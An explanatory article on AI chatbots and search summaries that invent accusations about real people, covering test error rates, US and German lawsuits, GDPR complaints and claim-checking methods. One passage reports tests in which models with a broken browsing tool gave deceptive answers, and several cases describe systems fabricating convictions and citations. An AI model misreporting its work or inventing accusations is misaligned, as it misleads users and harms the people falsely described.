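The argument about birthdays applies less well to whether someone has a criminal record than to the details of a conviction. Most accountants have never been convicted of anything, so a model that always answered "no" would nearly always be right. But the year, the court and the length of the prison term are as arbitrary as a birthday, and a model that has begun a sentence about Tennick's trial will fill them in anyway. The Benveniste case suggests that whether a model begins such a sentence depends partly on the question.

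Search helps a lot, because the model no longer has to rely on memory. OpenAI says every model in its exercise with Anthropic does extremely well on the same questions about people when it can browse. On the biography test, search cut o4-mini's error rate from 37.7% to 5.1%. But the people in these tests have pages about them. A search for Tennick might return her firm's website and a court report about a different Orla Tennick. It is unlikely to return a page stating that she has never been convicted, because people don't publish such pages, so the model would have to draw the right conclusion without one.

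Older models were bad at reporting that they had found nothing. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI gave models tasks that required browsing, but disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors. It classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, and 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. In a similar test for the 2026 card, with the search tool unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A broken tool differs from a search with no useful results, but both leave the model without the facts it needs, so the trend is encouraging.

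### From error rates to accusations

None of these studies reports how often an AI system falsely accuses someone, and their averages are a poor substitute. Two chatbots that each make 100 errors in 10,000 claims about people would have the same 1% error rate, even if one got 100 dates wrong and the other got 95 dates wrong and invented five criminal convictions.

An average error rate also depends on who and what the testers ask about. They mostly ask neutral questions about notable people, whereas the baker asked whether a private person had ever been in trouble. A developer could halve its error rate on celebrity biographies without reducing the risk of false statements about Tennick. Errors can also cluster around one person. If a model has learned to associate Tennick's name with fraud, it may give similar false answers to everyone who asks about her, even if it is accurate about other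 people.

Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. As an illustration, not an estimate, suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day about named people, each containing 7.5 claims, about what gpt-5-thinking averaged on typical ChatGPT prompts. Suppose also that 1% of the claims are false, as in that model's biographies with search, and that one false claim in 1,000 would seriously damage somebody's reputation. The chatbot would then make 750 seriously damaging false claims a day.

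- 10 million answers × 7.5 claims = 75 million claims a day
- 75 million claims × 1% = 750,000 false claims a day
- 750,000 false claims ÷ 1,000 = 750 damaging false claims a day

At 750 damaging false claims a day, the total is about 274,000 a year. With the 4.5% error rate that OpenAI measured for the same model on typical prompts, the daily figure would be 3,375. The estimate depends even more on the assumption that one false claim in 1,000 is damaging. At one in 100, the 750 would become 7,500, and at one in 10,000 it would become 75. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and none of the studies provides a real one.

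Far fewer than 750 people a day would have a case, because some of these answers would reach only the person they describe, and the people described in many of the others would never find out.

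## What have American courts decided about false AI statements?

By June 2026, the law scholar Eugene Volokh had counted only nine American suits over defamatory AI output, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). Only one, *Walters v. OpenAI*, is known to have ended in a judgment based on evidence. In two others, judges have refused to dismiss the case at the start.

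On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they could support a valid claim. A motion for summary judgment usually comes later, after the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses in discovery. The judge then asks whether the evidence leaves anything for a jury to decide.

### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of the pro-gun website AmmoLand.com, was writing about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington state's attorney general. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* recounts that he used ChatGPT to summarise the press release and the complaint. He first pasted passages from the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. Then he gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT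 replied that it could not open links, but when he tried again it produced a summary. According to this summary, the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation.

Walters was a spokesperson for the foundation but not a party to the lawsuit, which had nothing to do with embezzlement. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the claim suspicious. He knew within 90 minutes that it was false, and he never published it.

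Walters sued OpenAI the following month. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024, in a one-paragraph order that gave no reasons. On 19 May 2025, after discovery, she gave judgment for OpenAI on three separate grounds: the output did not state a fact about Walters, he could not prove fault, and he had suffered no harm. Law professor Eric Goldman quotes her order at length in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

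To decide whether the output stated a fact, Cason considered how "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" would have understood it. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and the lawsuit was too recent to be in its training text. OpenAI noted in a court filing that a line under the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and that its terms of use required users to verify text before publishing it. Cason concluded that a reader who knew all this would not have believed the accusation without checking it, and that Riehl himself had not believed it.

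Unlike Riehl, the bakery owner who asked about Orla Tennick had no court papers to compare with the answer, and perhaps no experience of ChatGPT's inventions. The general warning may be all that she and Riehl had in common, and the order doesn't settle whether a warning is enough on its own. Goldman observes that if it is, this kind of lawsuit is pointless. Volokh takes the opposite view in a post listed in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, arguing that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise it may well be wrong. The baker's decision supports him, because she had other accountants to choose from, and even a one-in-three chance that Tennick was a fraudster would have been reason enough to hire one of them.

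Cason's discussion of negligence matters more for AI developers. Georgia law requires a publisher to use the skill and care that others in its profession normally exercise. Walters therefore had to show what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done to prevent such errors, and that OpenAI had not done it. He offered no evidence on either point. Instead, he argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all because it knew the system would sometimes make things up.

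Cason rejected this. She wrote that Walters's theory would make OpenAI liable for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". That would be strict liability, not negligence. Likewise, the law does not treat printing a newspaper as negligent just because every editor knows that some stories will contain mistakes.

After this ruling, a plaintiff has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Walters could have hired an engineer to testify about one. ChatGPT had already displayed a message that it could not open Riehl's link, so a measure that stopped it from summarising documents it had not read might have prevented the accusation. Experts would have to judge whether OpenAI could have built that reliably in May 2023, and nobody raised the question before Cason. She found only that Walters had failed to show that OpenAI neglected a reasonable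 precaution, not that OpenAI had taken every one.

OpenAI supplied the evidence about precautions. Its expert called its efforts to avoid such errors "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut him. Goldman doubts that comparing a company with its industry will work well here, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry's standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller developers may not be able to afford to. He also expects expensive arguments about which industry to use for the comparison and whether a defendant should have adopted newer methods that worked better.

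Even proof of negligence would not have been enough for Walters. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that Cason classed him as a public figure, at least on gun rights, because he had joined that debate voluntarily and had a large audience he could use to respond. He therefore had to prove actual malice, and he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this output would probably be false.

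Finally, Walters admitted in his deposition that the output had done him no actual harm, which also ruled out presumed damages. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law requires first.

A trial court's order doesn't bind other courts, and Goldman thinks this case was too weak to reveal much about when developers might be liable. A private person who had lost clients and had warned the company beforehand would present a much harder case.

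### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has sued two AI developers. He first sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely placed him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser, according to Feiner in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, so no court decided whether the company had done anything wrong.

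Google contested Robert Starbuck's lawsuit, and on 24 July 2026 a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss it (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Her opinion takes its facts from Starbuck's complaint, so they are still allegations.

Starbuck says he first complained in December 2023, when he posted on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him, and he posted again in February 2024. He sent written notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and they reached Google's legal department. All 22 statements he is suing over came later, between 14 August and 17 October. They include false claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been convicted of assault, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google did not argue that any of the 22 was true.

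Starbuck's *Complaint* attributes many of the statements to Gemma, one of Google's chatbots. Gemma named accusers who do not exist and cited articles that *Rolling Stone* and other real publications had never run. Its links did not work. A reader who saw the citations without clicking the links would have had more reason to believe the accusations than if Gemma had cited nothing.

Google's main objection was about publication, since statements that only Starbuck had seen would not count as published. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that Google accused Starbuck of deliberately misusing its tools to make them hallucinate, and said he had not named "a single person who was actually misled".

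Adams thought he had alleged enough. He said that a woman had asked him whether there really were assault allegations against him, and that another person had told him they believed he took part in the riot. Both had got the idea from a Google AI tool. Adams argued that he did not need to name these two people yet, though his lawyer accepted that he would have to later. He also alleged that his children and colleagues had received the statements.

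Starbuck also had a much larger number, which came from the chatbot itself. According to the complaint, Google's AI "admitted" giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system that, by his own account, constantly produced false statements. Adams replied that she had to consider what was possible rather than probable, and that the chatbot's figure might be correct. She noted that federal courts apply a stricter standard at this stage than Delaware does.

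Discovery will probably discredit the figure. A language model produces such a number the same way it produces an invented criminal conviction, and it normally has no access to records of other people's conversations. In The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Volokh wrote that a chatbot's statements about the facts and the law are not evidence of either. Google's logs would be much better evidence of who saw which statements, and discovery may force Google to produce them.

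Google relied on *Walters* to argue that the complaint had to show that a reader could reasonably have believed the statements and that someone did believe them. Adams distinguished *Walters* on two grounds. First, under Delaware law, the test is whether a third party would understand a statement as defamatory, so Starbuck does not have to prove that anyone believed it. Second, Cason decided what a reasonable reader would think after seeing evidence of what Riehl knew and which warnings he had read, and Adams had no such evidence.

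Both sides accepted, for this motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice and, as *Sullivan* requires, trace it to the people at Google responsible for the statements. Walters failed on this point because nobody at OpenAI knew about the output. According to Adams, Starbuck might win if his notices identified the same 22 falsehoods and reached the staff who police the system's output, and if those staff could have acted but did nothing while other users kept receiving the statements.

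Google responded that the complaint did not reproduce the notices, and that they had gone to its lawyers instead of its engineers. Adams pointed out that Google had not produced them either. She also doubted that the lawyers had no part in policing the output, since managing these tools is "certainly a team effort". She found further support for malice in the invented sources, and she refused to disregard the old posts about Bard because Google had since merged Bard into Gemini. She also allowed Starbuck to rely on the chatbot's statement that Google had deliberately engineered it to be biased against him. She called that theory "sensational", but said discovery could test it.

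The content of the notices will matter a great deal. Starbuck could tell Google that a particular accusation was false, but he could hardly identify one the system had not generated yet. The claim that he had shot a man appeared on 17 October, more than two months after the second notice. If neither notice mentioned a shooting, he would probably have to argue that Google was reckless to let the system keep answering questions about him once it knew the system repeatedly invented crimes. The test in *St. Amant* is whether a defendant seriously doubted the truth of a publication. It isn't clear that general doubts about a system's answers on one person would meet that test, and Adams did not have to decide whether they would.

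She declined to rule on the effect of Google's disclaimers because she did not know which ones Google had shown, or to whom. She did not find that the statements were false or that Google was liable. She stated in a footnote that she was taking no position on whether AI output can be defamatory, since Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene, a former prisoner who helped the FBI, sued Google over AI Overviews that, he says, described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The television series *Black Bird* tells the story of his attempt to get a suspected serial killer to confess in prison, so the software may have confused the two men.

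Google argued that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not take an AI Overview as fact, as Mealey's *Google* (2026) reported in January. According to a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of Keene's suit proceed in September 2026. The blog reports that he considered whether a disclaimer had appeared at all to be a disputed fact, so he could not dismiss the claim on that basis. The surviving part covers a statement from 27 June 2025. Keene's lawyers have dropped another exhibit and the related allegations, which they say the court dismissed at Google's request.

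Like Starbuck, Keene has to prove actual malice, because the court is treating him as a limited public figure. He says he complained on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately for what it called an unknown error. His amended complaint of 14 October 2026 adds newer statements, alleging that on 15 June 2026, more than a year after he first complained, an AI Overview again described him as serving life without parole.

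If Keene can prove this, he will avoid one of Starbuck's difficulties, because Google will have repeated a falsehood he had specifically complained about. Some of his other new examples are less clear. One Overview called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and another stated that he went to prison in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene says he never sold guns and never faced a weapons charge, but these statements are much closer to his real history than the murder claims were, and a complaint about murders would not have alerted Google to them. He seeks at least $2.5 million on the first page of the complaint and apparently $250 million later.

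### Lost contracts and misread documents

Wolf River Electric, which installs solar panels in Minnesota, may have the strongest claim of all, because it can point to customers it lost. The complaint attached to its *Summons* (2025) describes a false AI-written answer that the company's employees found on Google in September 2024. The answer said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices, such as hidden fees and high-pressure tactics.

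Google's answer cited four pages, and the company's lawyer went through each one. The attorney general's announcement of a real case listed ten solar-related parties, but not Wolf River. A local news article about that case did not mention Wolf River either. The other two pages, a newspaper article about hidden fees in the solar business and a customer review, did not mention a lawsuit against Wolf River. The system seems to have linked a real lawsuit to the wrong company. Comparing its answer with the cited pages would probably have exposed the error.

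Google's autocomplete feature made things worse by suggesting "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name. The accusation also changed with the search terms. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes one version that dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A complaint about the exact wording of one answer would not have covered the others.

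According to the complaint, a customer who had read the claims cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025, even though the chief executive assured them that the claims were false. The company puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google can dispute how much of the lost business had other causes. But in *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh considers the case much stronger than earlier ones, partly because the company does not appear to be a public figure. If he is right, the company may need to prove only negligence, and a court may have to decide what reasonable care requires of an AI company, a question on which the plaintiff in *Walters* offered no evidence.

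Google tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court on 9 January 2026 because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. No ruling on the substance appears to have followed.

Microsoft's Bing search engine confused Jeffery Battle, an aerospace expert, with a convicted terrorist. His claim has not had a public ruling either. A federal judge in Maryland sent it to private arbitration in October 2024. Mistaken identity of this kind should be relatively easy to prove, but other companies will probably not learn from the arbitration how much care they must take with names.

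Sergii Grybniak brought the suits that Volokh counted as the eighth and ninth, against Google and X, over a subtler error. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had accused him of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found only that he had failed to register the sale, and it left the fraud allegations for trial. He then settled without admitting or denying the SEC's claims. According to his complaints, the companies' AI systems reported that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud or deception, and continued to do so after he told both companies it was wrong.

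"The SEC accused Grybniak of fraud" would have been accurate. A newspaper editor would recognise this mistake at once, and Volokh notes that such claims are common in ordinary libel suits against newspapers.

No American jury appears to have reached a verdict in any suit of this kind by early December 2026.

### Section 230

Websites in the United States usually have a much simpler defence against defamation suits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a user of a local forum writes that Tennick defrauded her clients, Tennick can sue the user but not the forum. Courts have applied this protection even when the service knew about the complaint and left the post up.

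The wording of Section 230 weighs against giving AI companies the same immunity. The law protects a service only from liability for other people's content, and it counts anyone who helped create or develop information as a provider of it. When a chatbot invents a conviction, no outside author wrote the sentence. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Justice Gorsuch suggested much the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but the Court did not rule on the question.

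A developer could answer that its model only rearranges what other people have written, in response to a user's prompt. This argument is most persuasive when a search tool copies a defamatory passage word for word from a web page. It is weak in Wolf River's case, where none of the cited pages contained the accusation. Grybniak's suits fall between these two situations, since the SEC did accuse him of fraud but the AI systems apparently added the court's finding.

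Neither *Walters* nor *Starbuck* tested the Section 230 argument. Google did not include it among its three grounds for dismissing Starbuck's suit, and Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* does not list it among the arguments in OpenAI's early motion against Walters. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT's output was not a publication, that Riehl did not understand it as defamatory, and that Walters could not show actual malice. A company could still raise Section 230 in another case. If a court accepted that defense, complaints like Starbuck's and Keene's would lose most of their legal force, because a company that has immunity for a statement keeps it even after learning that the statement is false.

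### The main cases

The table gives the position in early December 2026. The entries on notice rest on what the plaintiffs say.

| Case | Setting | Prior notice | Stage reached | What the ruling says about care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia) | ChatGPT summary that one journalist requested | None | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | Knowing that a system can err is not negligence; the plaintiff must show what a reasonable developer would have done |
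| *Starbuck v. Meta* (Delaware) | Chatbot | No court examined it | Settlement, August 2025 | No ruling |
| *Starbuck v. Google* (Delaware) | Chatbots | Posts on X in 2023 and 2024; notices to the legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025 | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 | Failing to act on a warning could help to prove actual malice |
| *Keene v. Google* (federal court, Illinois) | AI Overviews | Complaints from May 2025 onwards | Part of the case survived in September 2026; amended complaint in October | A disclaimer does not end the case while the parties dispute whether it appeared |
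| *LTL LED (Wolf River Electric) v. Google* (Minnesota) | AI Overviews | No court has examined it | Back in state court since January 2026 | No ruling on care |
| *Battle v. Microsoft* (federal court, Maryland) | Bing search answer | No court examined it | Sent to arbitration, October 2024 | No ruling on care |
| Grybniak's suits against Google and X | Google AI and Grok | Told both companies of the error | Volokh reported both suits in June 2026 | No ruling known |

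## What have courts and regulators outside the United States decided?

While most of the American suits against Google are awaiting discovery or trial, German courts have already ordered the company to stop showing certain false statements. One reason is that the German claimants asked only for an order to stop, not for damages. A German court can grant such an order within weeks, based on sworn statements. It can act against any *Störer* ("interferer"), meaning someone who causes an unlawful interference with another's rights, even if they were not careless or otherwise at fault. The German judges therefore had to decide a slightly different question from the American ones, namely whether a company is responsible for a statement as soon as its system shows it or only after somebody complains.

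### Two publishers and other firms' scams

The most detailed answer is a judgment of 28 May 2026 by a regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026). The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the publishing house's trading name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview. One version began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It then listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps, frequent changes of name and ignored letters, and ended with advice for readers.

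The central accusations concerned other firms. The first source the Overview listed was a law firm's warning about a different company, and it did not mention the publishers. Wolf River Electric describes much the same error in Minnesota.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 and 26 January | Two searches produce Overviews that link the publishers to scams |
| 2 February | The publishers' lawyers demand a binding promise to stop. Google replies the same day that it cannot process complaints sent to that email address, and refers them to an online form, which they use |
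| 10 February | According to the publishers, another search produces an Overview that is similar in its main points |
| 24 February | Google asks for more information about the complaint |
| By the time of the judgment | New Overviews warn readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm |

Google took 22 days to ask a question about the complaint. The later Overviews suggest that its system could tell the companies apart, which makes the delay harder to excuse.

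### Why the court treated the Overview as Google's own statement

Google argued that it only runs a search engine, which displays other people's information automatically. That would have helped it a good deal, because in 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine need not vet the pages it lists. It has to act only when someone points out a violation that is obvious at first glance. The judges reasoned that nobody could use the internet sensibly without search engines, and that an operator usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages. The court had been somewhat stricter in a 2013 case about autocomplete, because Google's own software forms the word combinations, but even then Google had to act only once it knew of the problem.

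The Munich court thought an AI Overview went well beyond both. The Overview answered the user's question in its own words and with its own structure. It also connected the publishers with the scam firms, which none of the linked pages did. The court held Google responsible for the results because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. It reasoned that although a search engine cannot easily investigate what third parties have written, Google could check these statements, at least by comparing them with the pages they were based on. Xu and colleagues automated that comparison in their study of Overviews, so such a check is feasible.

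The judges also doubted that people need Overviews the way they need search engines, since a list of links already makes the volume of information manageable. Google's lawyers said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

The lawyers also argued that users know not to trust AI-generated text blindly and can follow the links to check it. A similar argument helped OpenAI in *Walters*. The court accepted that users could check, but said that a person who makes a false statement is liable even if further research would expose it as false. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages. If a headline makes a complete claim by itself, the publisher can be liable for it even when the article inside is accurate, because many people read only the headline. The Overview also made a complete claim, and nothing in its text indicated that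 it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

Finally, the court considered what would happen if Google had to act only on obvious violations. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never accused them. Under that rule, they could not sue Google either if it took some research to see that the Overview was wrong. Google had itself argued that it could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other firms, so the complaint did not reveal an obvious violation. Mistaken identity is often not obvious to an outsider, so a rule limited to obvious errors would leave many victims without a remedy.

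### Accusation by accusation

The court examined the Overviews one statement at a time, as a fact-checker would. Where a factual statement was likely to damage the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that it was true. Google cited angry reviews on rating sites, and some customers had complained about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court said that reviews by unknown users do not establish facts, and that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them.

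This part of the judgment is stricter than the advice to compare an answer with its sources. An Overview that condensed several bad reviews into "the company ignores written enquiries" might well pass that comparison, but Google would still have to prove that the statement was true, which a newspaper would call corroboration. The court did not decide whether "some customers complain that the company ignores them" would have been acceptable.

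The publishers lost on two points. The first was a statement in one Overview that they worked with a particular debt-collection agency. The court did not think this would harm anyone's business reputation, so the publishers had to prove it false, and their sworn statement did not cover it. The second was the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither Overview contained that claim. At most, readers might infer it, and the court did not consider that grounds for a ban.

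The court considered the accusation of "dubious business practices" an opinion, and German law protects opinions strongly. It still ruled against Google because this opinion rested on the false link with the scam firms. The court also gave limited weight to Google's freedom of expression, since an algorithm had generated the opinion and it did not express anyone's conviction. Google therefore bears a publisher's responsibility for what its system writes, but gets less protection than a publisher would for its opinions.

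Google also argued that the problem was resolved because its system no longer produced the disputed texts. The court disagreed, because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached and could not rule out that the same accusations would reappear. The order therefore forbids Google to repeat them, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each violation, and it is not limited to Germany. A newspaper can mostly obey such an order by not republishing an old article, but Google has to keep the accusations out of new texts that its system composes for each search.

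### What the Munich judgment leaves open

The court called Google a direct interferer, which suggests that Google is responsible from the start. But it also remarked that a check might be required only after someone points out the problem. It did not have to choose, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. It ruled out limiting the check to obvious violations.

Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, an article for Oxford University's law faculty, stresses authorship and concludes that a company "owns what that system says", while *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), from the law firm Grünecker, suggests that the duty to verify a statement after a complaint may matter more to search engines in practice. A duty that begins only after a complaint would not help someone like Orla Tennick, who never learned of the accusation.

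The judgment is also only an interim injunction, which the judges based on documents and sworn statements without hearing the fuller evidence a trial allows. Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, reported for Reuters on 12 June that Google would appeal. So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, quoted a spokesperson as saying that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not about how AI Overviews work in general. No court appears to have decided an appeal by early December.

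### Other German rulings

In September 2026 the regional court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to an individual. The claimant was a doctor who had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital until June. On 28 August a colleague alerted him to an answer in AI Mode, a part of Google Search that writes longer texts. It appeared when someone searched for his name together with "Freistellung", the German word for releasing an employee from duties. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, recounts that the answer credited him with such a release, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits. All of these concerned a different former professor. The criminal case was one of sexual coercion, according to another law firm's account, Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*

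The doctor wrote to Google the same day and explained the mix-up, but Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September did not help either. On 24 September, less than four weeks after the colleague's tip, the court banned three versions of the text.

The Aachen judges thought Google could easily have discovered the error. In a passage that Pfitzer quotes, they reasoned that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, it would have found the statements to be false. That check is useful only if the AI goes back to the sources, because a system that accepts every objection would also clear people who really were convicted. The judges also had an advantage, because they already knew that the criminal case had been against someone else. Löffel Abrar note that the court issued the order without hearing Google first, so Google's arguments were tested less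 than in Munich.

Vetrugno mentions that on 23 September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg applied personality rights, which cover a person's or an organisation's reputation, to a claim a chatbot had made up. xAI's Grok had falsely said on X that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. Grok posts its replies on X publicly, so the case did not raise the problem of a private chat with a single reader.

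Google won a trademark case in Berlin four days after it lost in Munich. A perfume maker objected that AI-generated answers to a request for "scent twins" named its brands and linked to shops selling cheaper imitations. Google's software generates a new answer for each search, so the same search may not produce the same answer twice (LG Berlin II, 2026). The court found that Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court reasoned that a reasonably attentive user sees such an answer as a form of search result drawn from other people's websites and knows that Google does not sell perfume.

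The Berlin ruling is weak authority on false accusations because the court was deciding a very different legal question. Still, the Berlin and Munich courts differed on what users think they are reading. SKW Schwarz reconcile the rulings by noting that the Berlin answers stayed close to the linked results, whereas the Munich Overviews added new accusations. Grünecker prefer the Berlin approach and warn that holding companies liable for every generated answer would push them to block too much. In *Gertz*, the U.S. Supreme Court likewise worried that liability would suppress true statements. The concern is fair, though neither the Munich publishers nor the Aachen doctor had asked Google to suppress anything true.

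An Overview that accurately repeats a newspaper's false accusation would be a hard case. It would look more like the Berlin case on SKW Schwarz's reading, but the Munich court's treatment of the customer reviews supports the opposite conclusion.

Two further rulings used competition law. In Frankfurt, a group of doctors tried to stop an Overview about penis enlargement, which they said described the operation wrongly. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI overview lawsuit* reports that the court rejected their application on 10 September 2025 because the text was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. The judges did think that, because Google is so dominant, a false Overview could unlawfully obstruct its competitors. The doctors had complained of lost clicks in their application, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, so the case had little to do with reputation.

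In May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm, Germany, held a company offering beauty treatments responsible under unfair-competition law for false but flattering statements by its website's chatbot. A consumer association had sued because the chatbot credited the two doctors running the company with specialist titles they do not hold. The company had presumably neither written the statements nor built the underlying model, but it had put the chatbot on its site. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may therefore be the first German court at that level to rule on who is responsible for a chatbot's statements.

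### Canada and Australia

In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely described him as a sex offender. A First Nation in Nova Scotia had cancelled one of his concerts in December 2025 after seeing such a summary, and later apologised to him. Unlike Walters, MacIsaac can therefore name a reader who believed the accusation and acted on it.

Canadian libel law would also suit him better than American law. Once a claimant shows that a defendant published defamatory words about him, the courts presume that the words are false, and he does not have to prove carelessness. A defendant can plead responsible communication on a matter of public interest, which resembles the *Reynolds* defence. Google would find it difficult to show that it took the required care over text its software generated in a moment.

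Brian Hood, the Australian whistleblower whom ChatGPT named as a culprit, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023. He later decided not to sue, so no Australian court ruled on his claim.

### False statements as inaccurate data

The Munich publishers could not rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it protects only natural persons. The court found that the EU's AI Act did not help them either, since at most it would have let them complain to a market surveillance authority. An individual in the EU can rely on the GDPR, which defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. This includes false information, so "Orla Tennick went to prison for fraud" would be personal data about her even if it were untrue.

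Article 5 of the regulation requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, bearing in mind what it uses the data for. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Companies normally have a month to respond to a request and may not charge for it. If a company refuses, the person can complain to a data protection authority, which can order a correction. The authority can also fine the company for breaching these rules, up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

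Unlike defamation law, this route does not require the person to show that anybody else read the statement, and the statement does not have to harm their reputation. Even a wrong date of birth counts as inaccurate. Tennick could therefore have demanded a correction even if only she had seen the answer.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer got his home town and the number and sex of his children right, so someone who knew him slightly might have believed the rest. In March 2025 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the statement and adjust its model.

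The complaint raises the question of what accuracy means for a system that predicts text. A developer can argue that it never offered the output as a reliable record and that it warns users about mistakes. The wording of Article 5 gives this argument some support, because it ties accuracy to the purpose for which a company uses the data. noyb replied that a company cannot spread false information and make up for it with a small disclaimer. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT, a task force of European data protection authorities had similarly said that warnings are useful for preventing misunderstandings but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. It also observed that users are likely to take ChatGPT's statements about people as fact.

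A second difficulty is that a language model has no entry for Holmen that an engineer could open and edit, the way a bank can overwrite a wrong address. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called him a murderer, but noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. On noyb's reading of the law, it may not be enough to stop ChatGPT from repeating the claim, which goes further than the order the publishers won in Munich.

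Newspapers rarely face demands of this kind, because the GDPR requires member states to exempt journalism from many of its rules where this is necessary to protect free expression. An AI developer held to an editor's standard of care might reasonably ask for the same exemption, but it would have trouble showing that an answer was journalism if nobody had reported, checked or approved it.

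## Can an AI system check a claim about a person before showing it?

An AI system can check a draft answer before the user sees it, much as a fact-checker at *The New Yorker* works through a writer's text. The developer holds the draft back while software, usually with further calls to a language model, tests the claims in it. For an answer about a person, a full check would have seven steps:

1. detect that the draft is about a real person
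2. split it into single claims
3. mark the claims that would damage the person if they were false
4. search for evidence on those claims
5. confirm that the evidence is about the same person
6. test whether the evidence supports each claim
7. keep the claim, soften it, attribute it to its source or delete it

None of the systems described below performs all seven, but researchers have tested most of the steps separately.

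Detecting a mention of a person takes more than a list of well-known names. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), Grok 4.5 named an individual in 38.0% of 600 answers, but only 6.7% of the answers named someone on a fixed roster. No such roster would include Orla Tennick. The software also has to detect descriptions that identify someone without naming them.

Each claim must then make sense on its own, because a search for "she pleaded guilty in 2019" finds nothing useful. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research tool that uses a language model to produce such claims. It drops unverifiable content, replaces pronouns with what they refer to, and skips any sentence that is still ambiguous in context. A system that screens accusations would have to rewrite or delete an ambiguous sentence, because skipping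 it would let the user read it unchecked.

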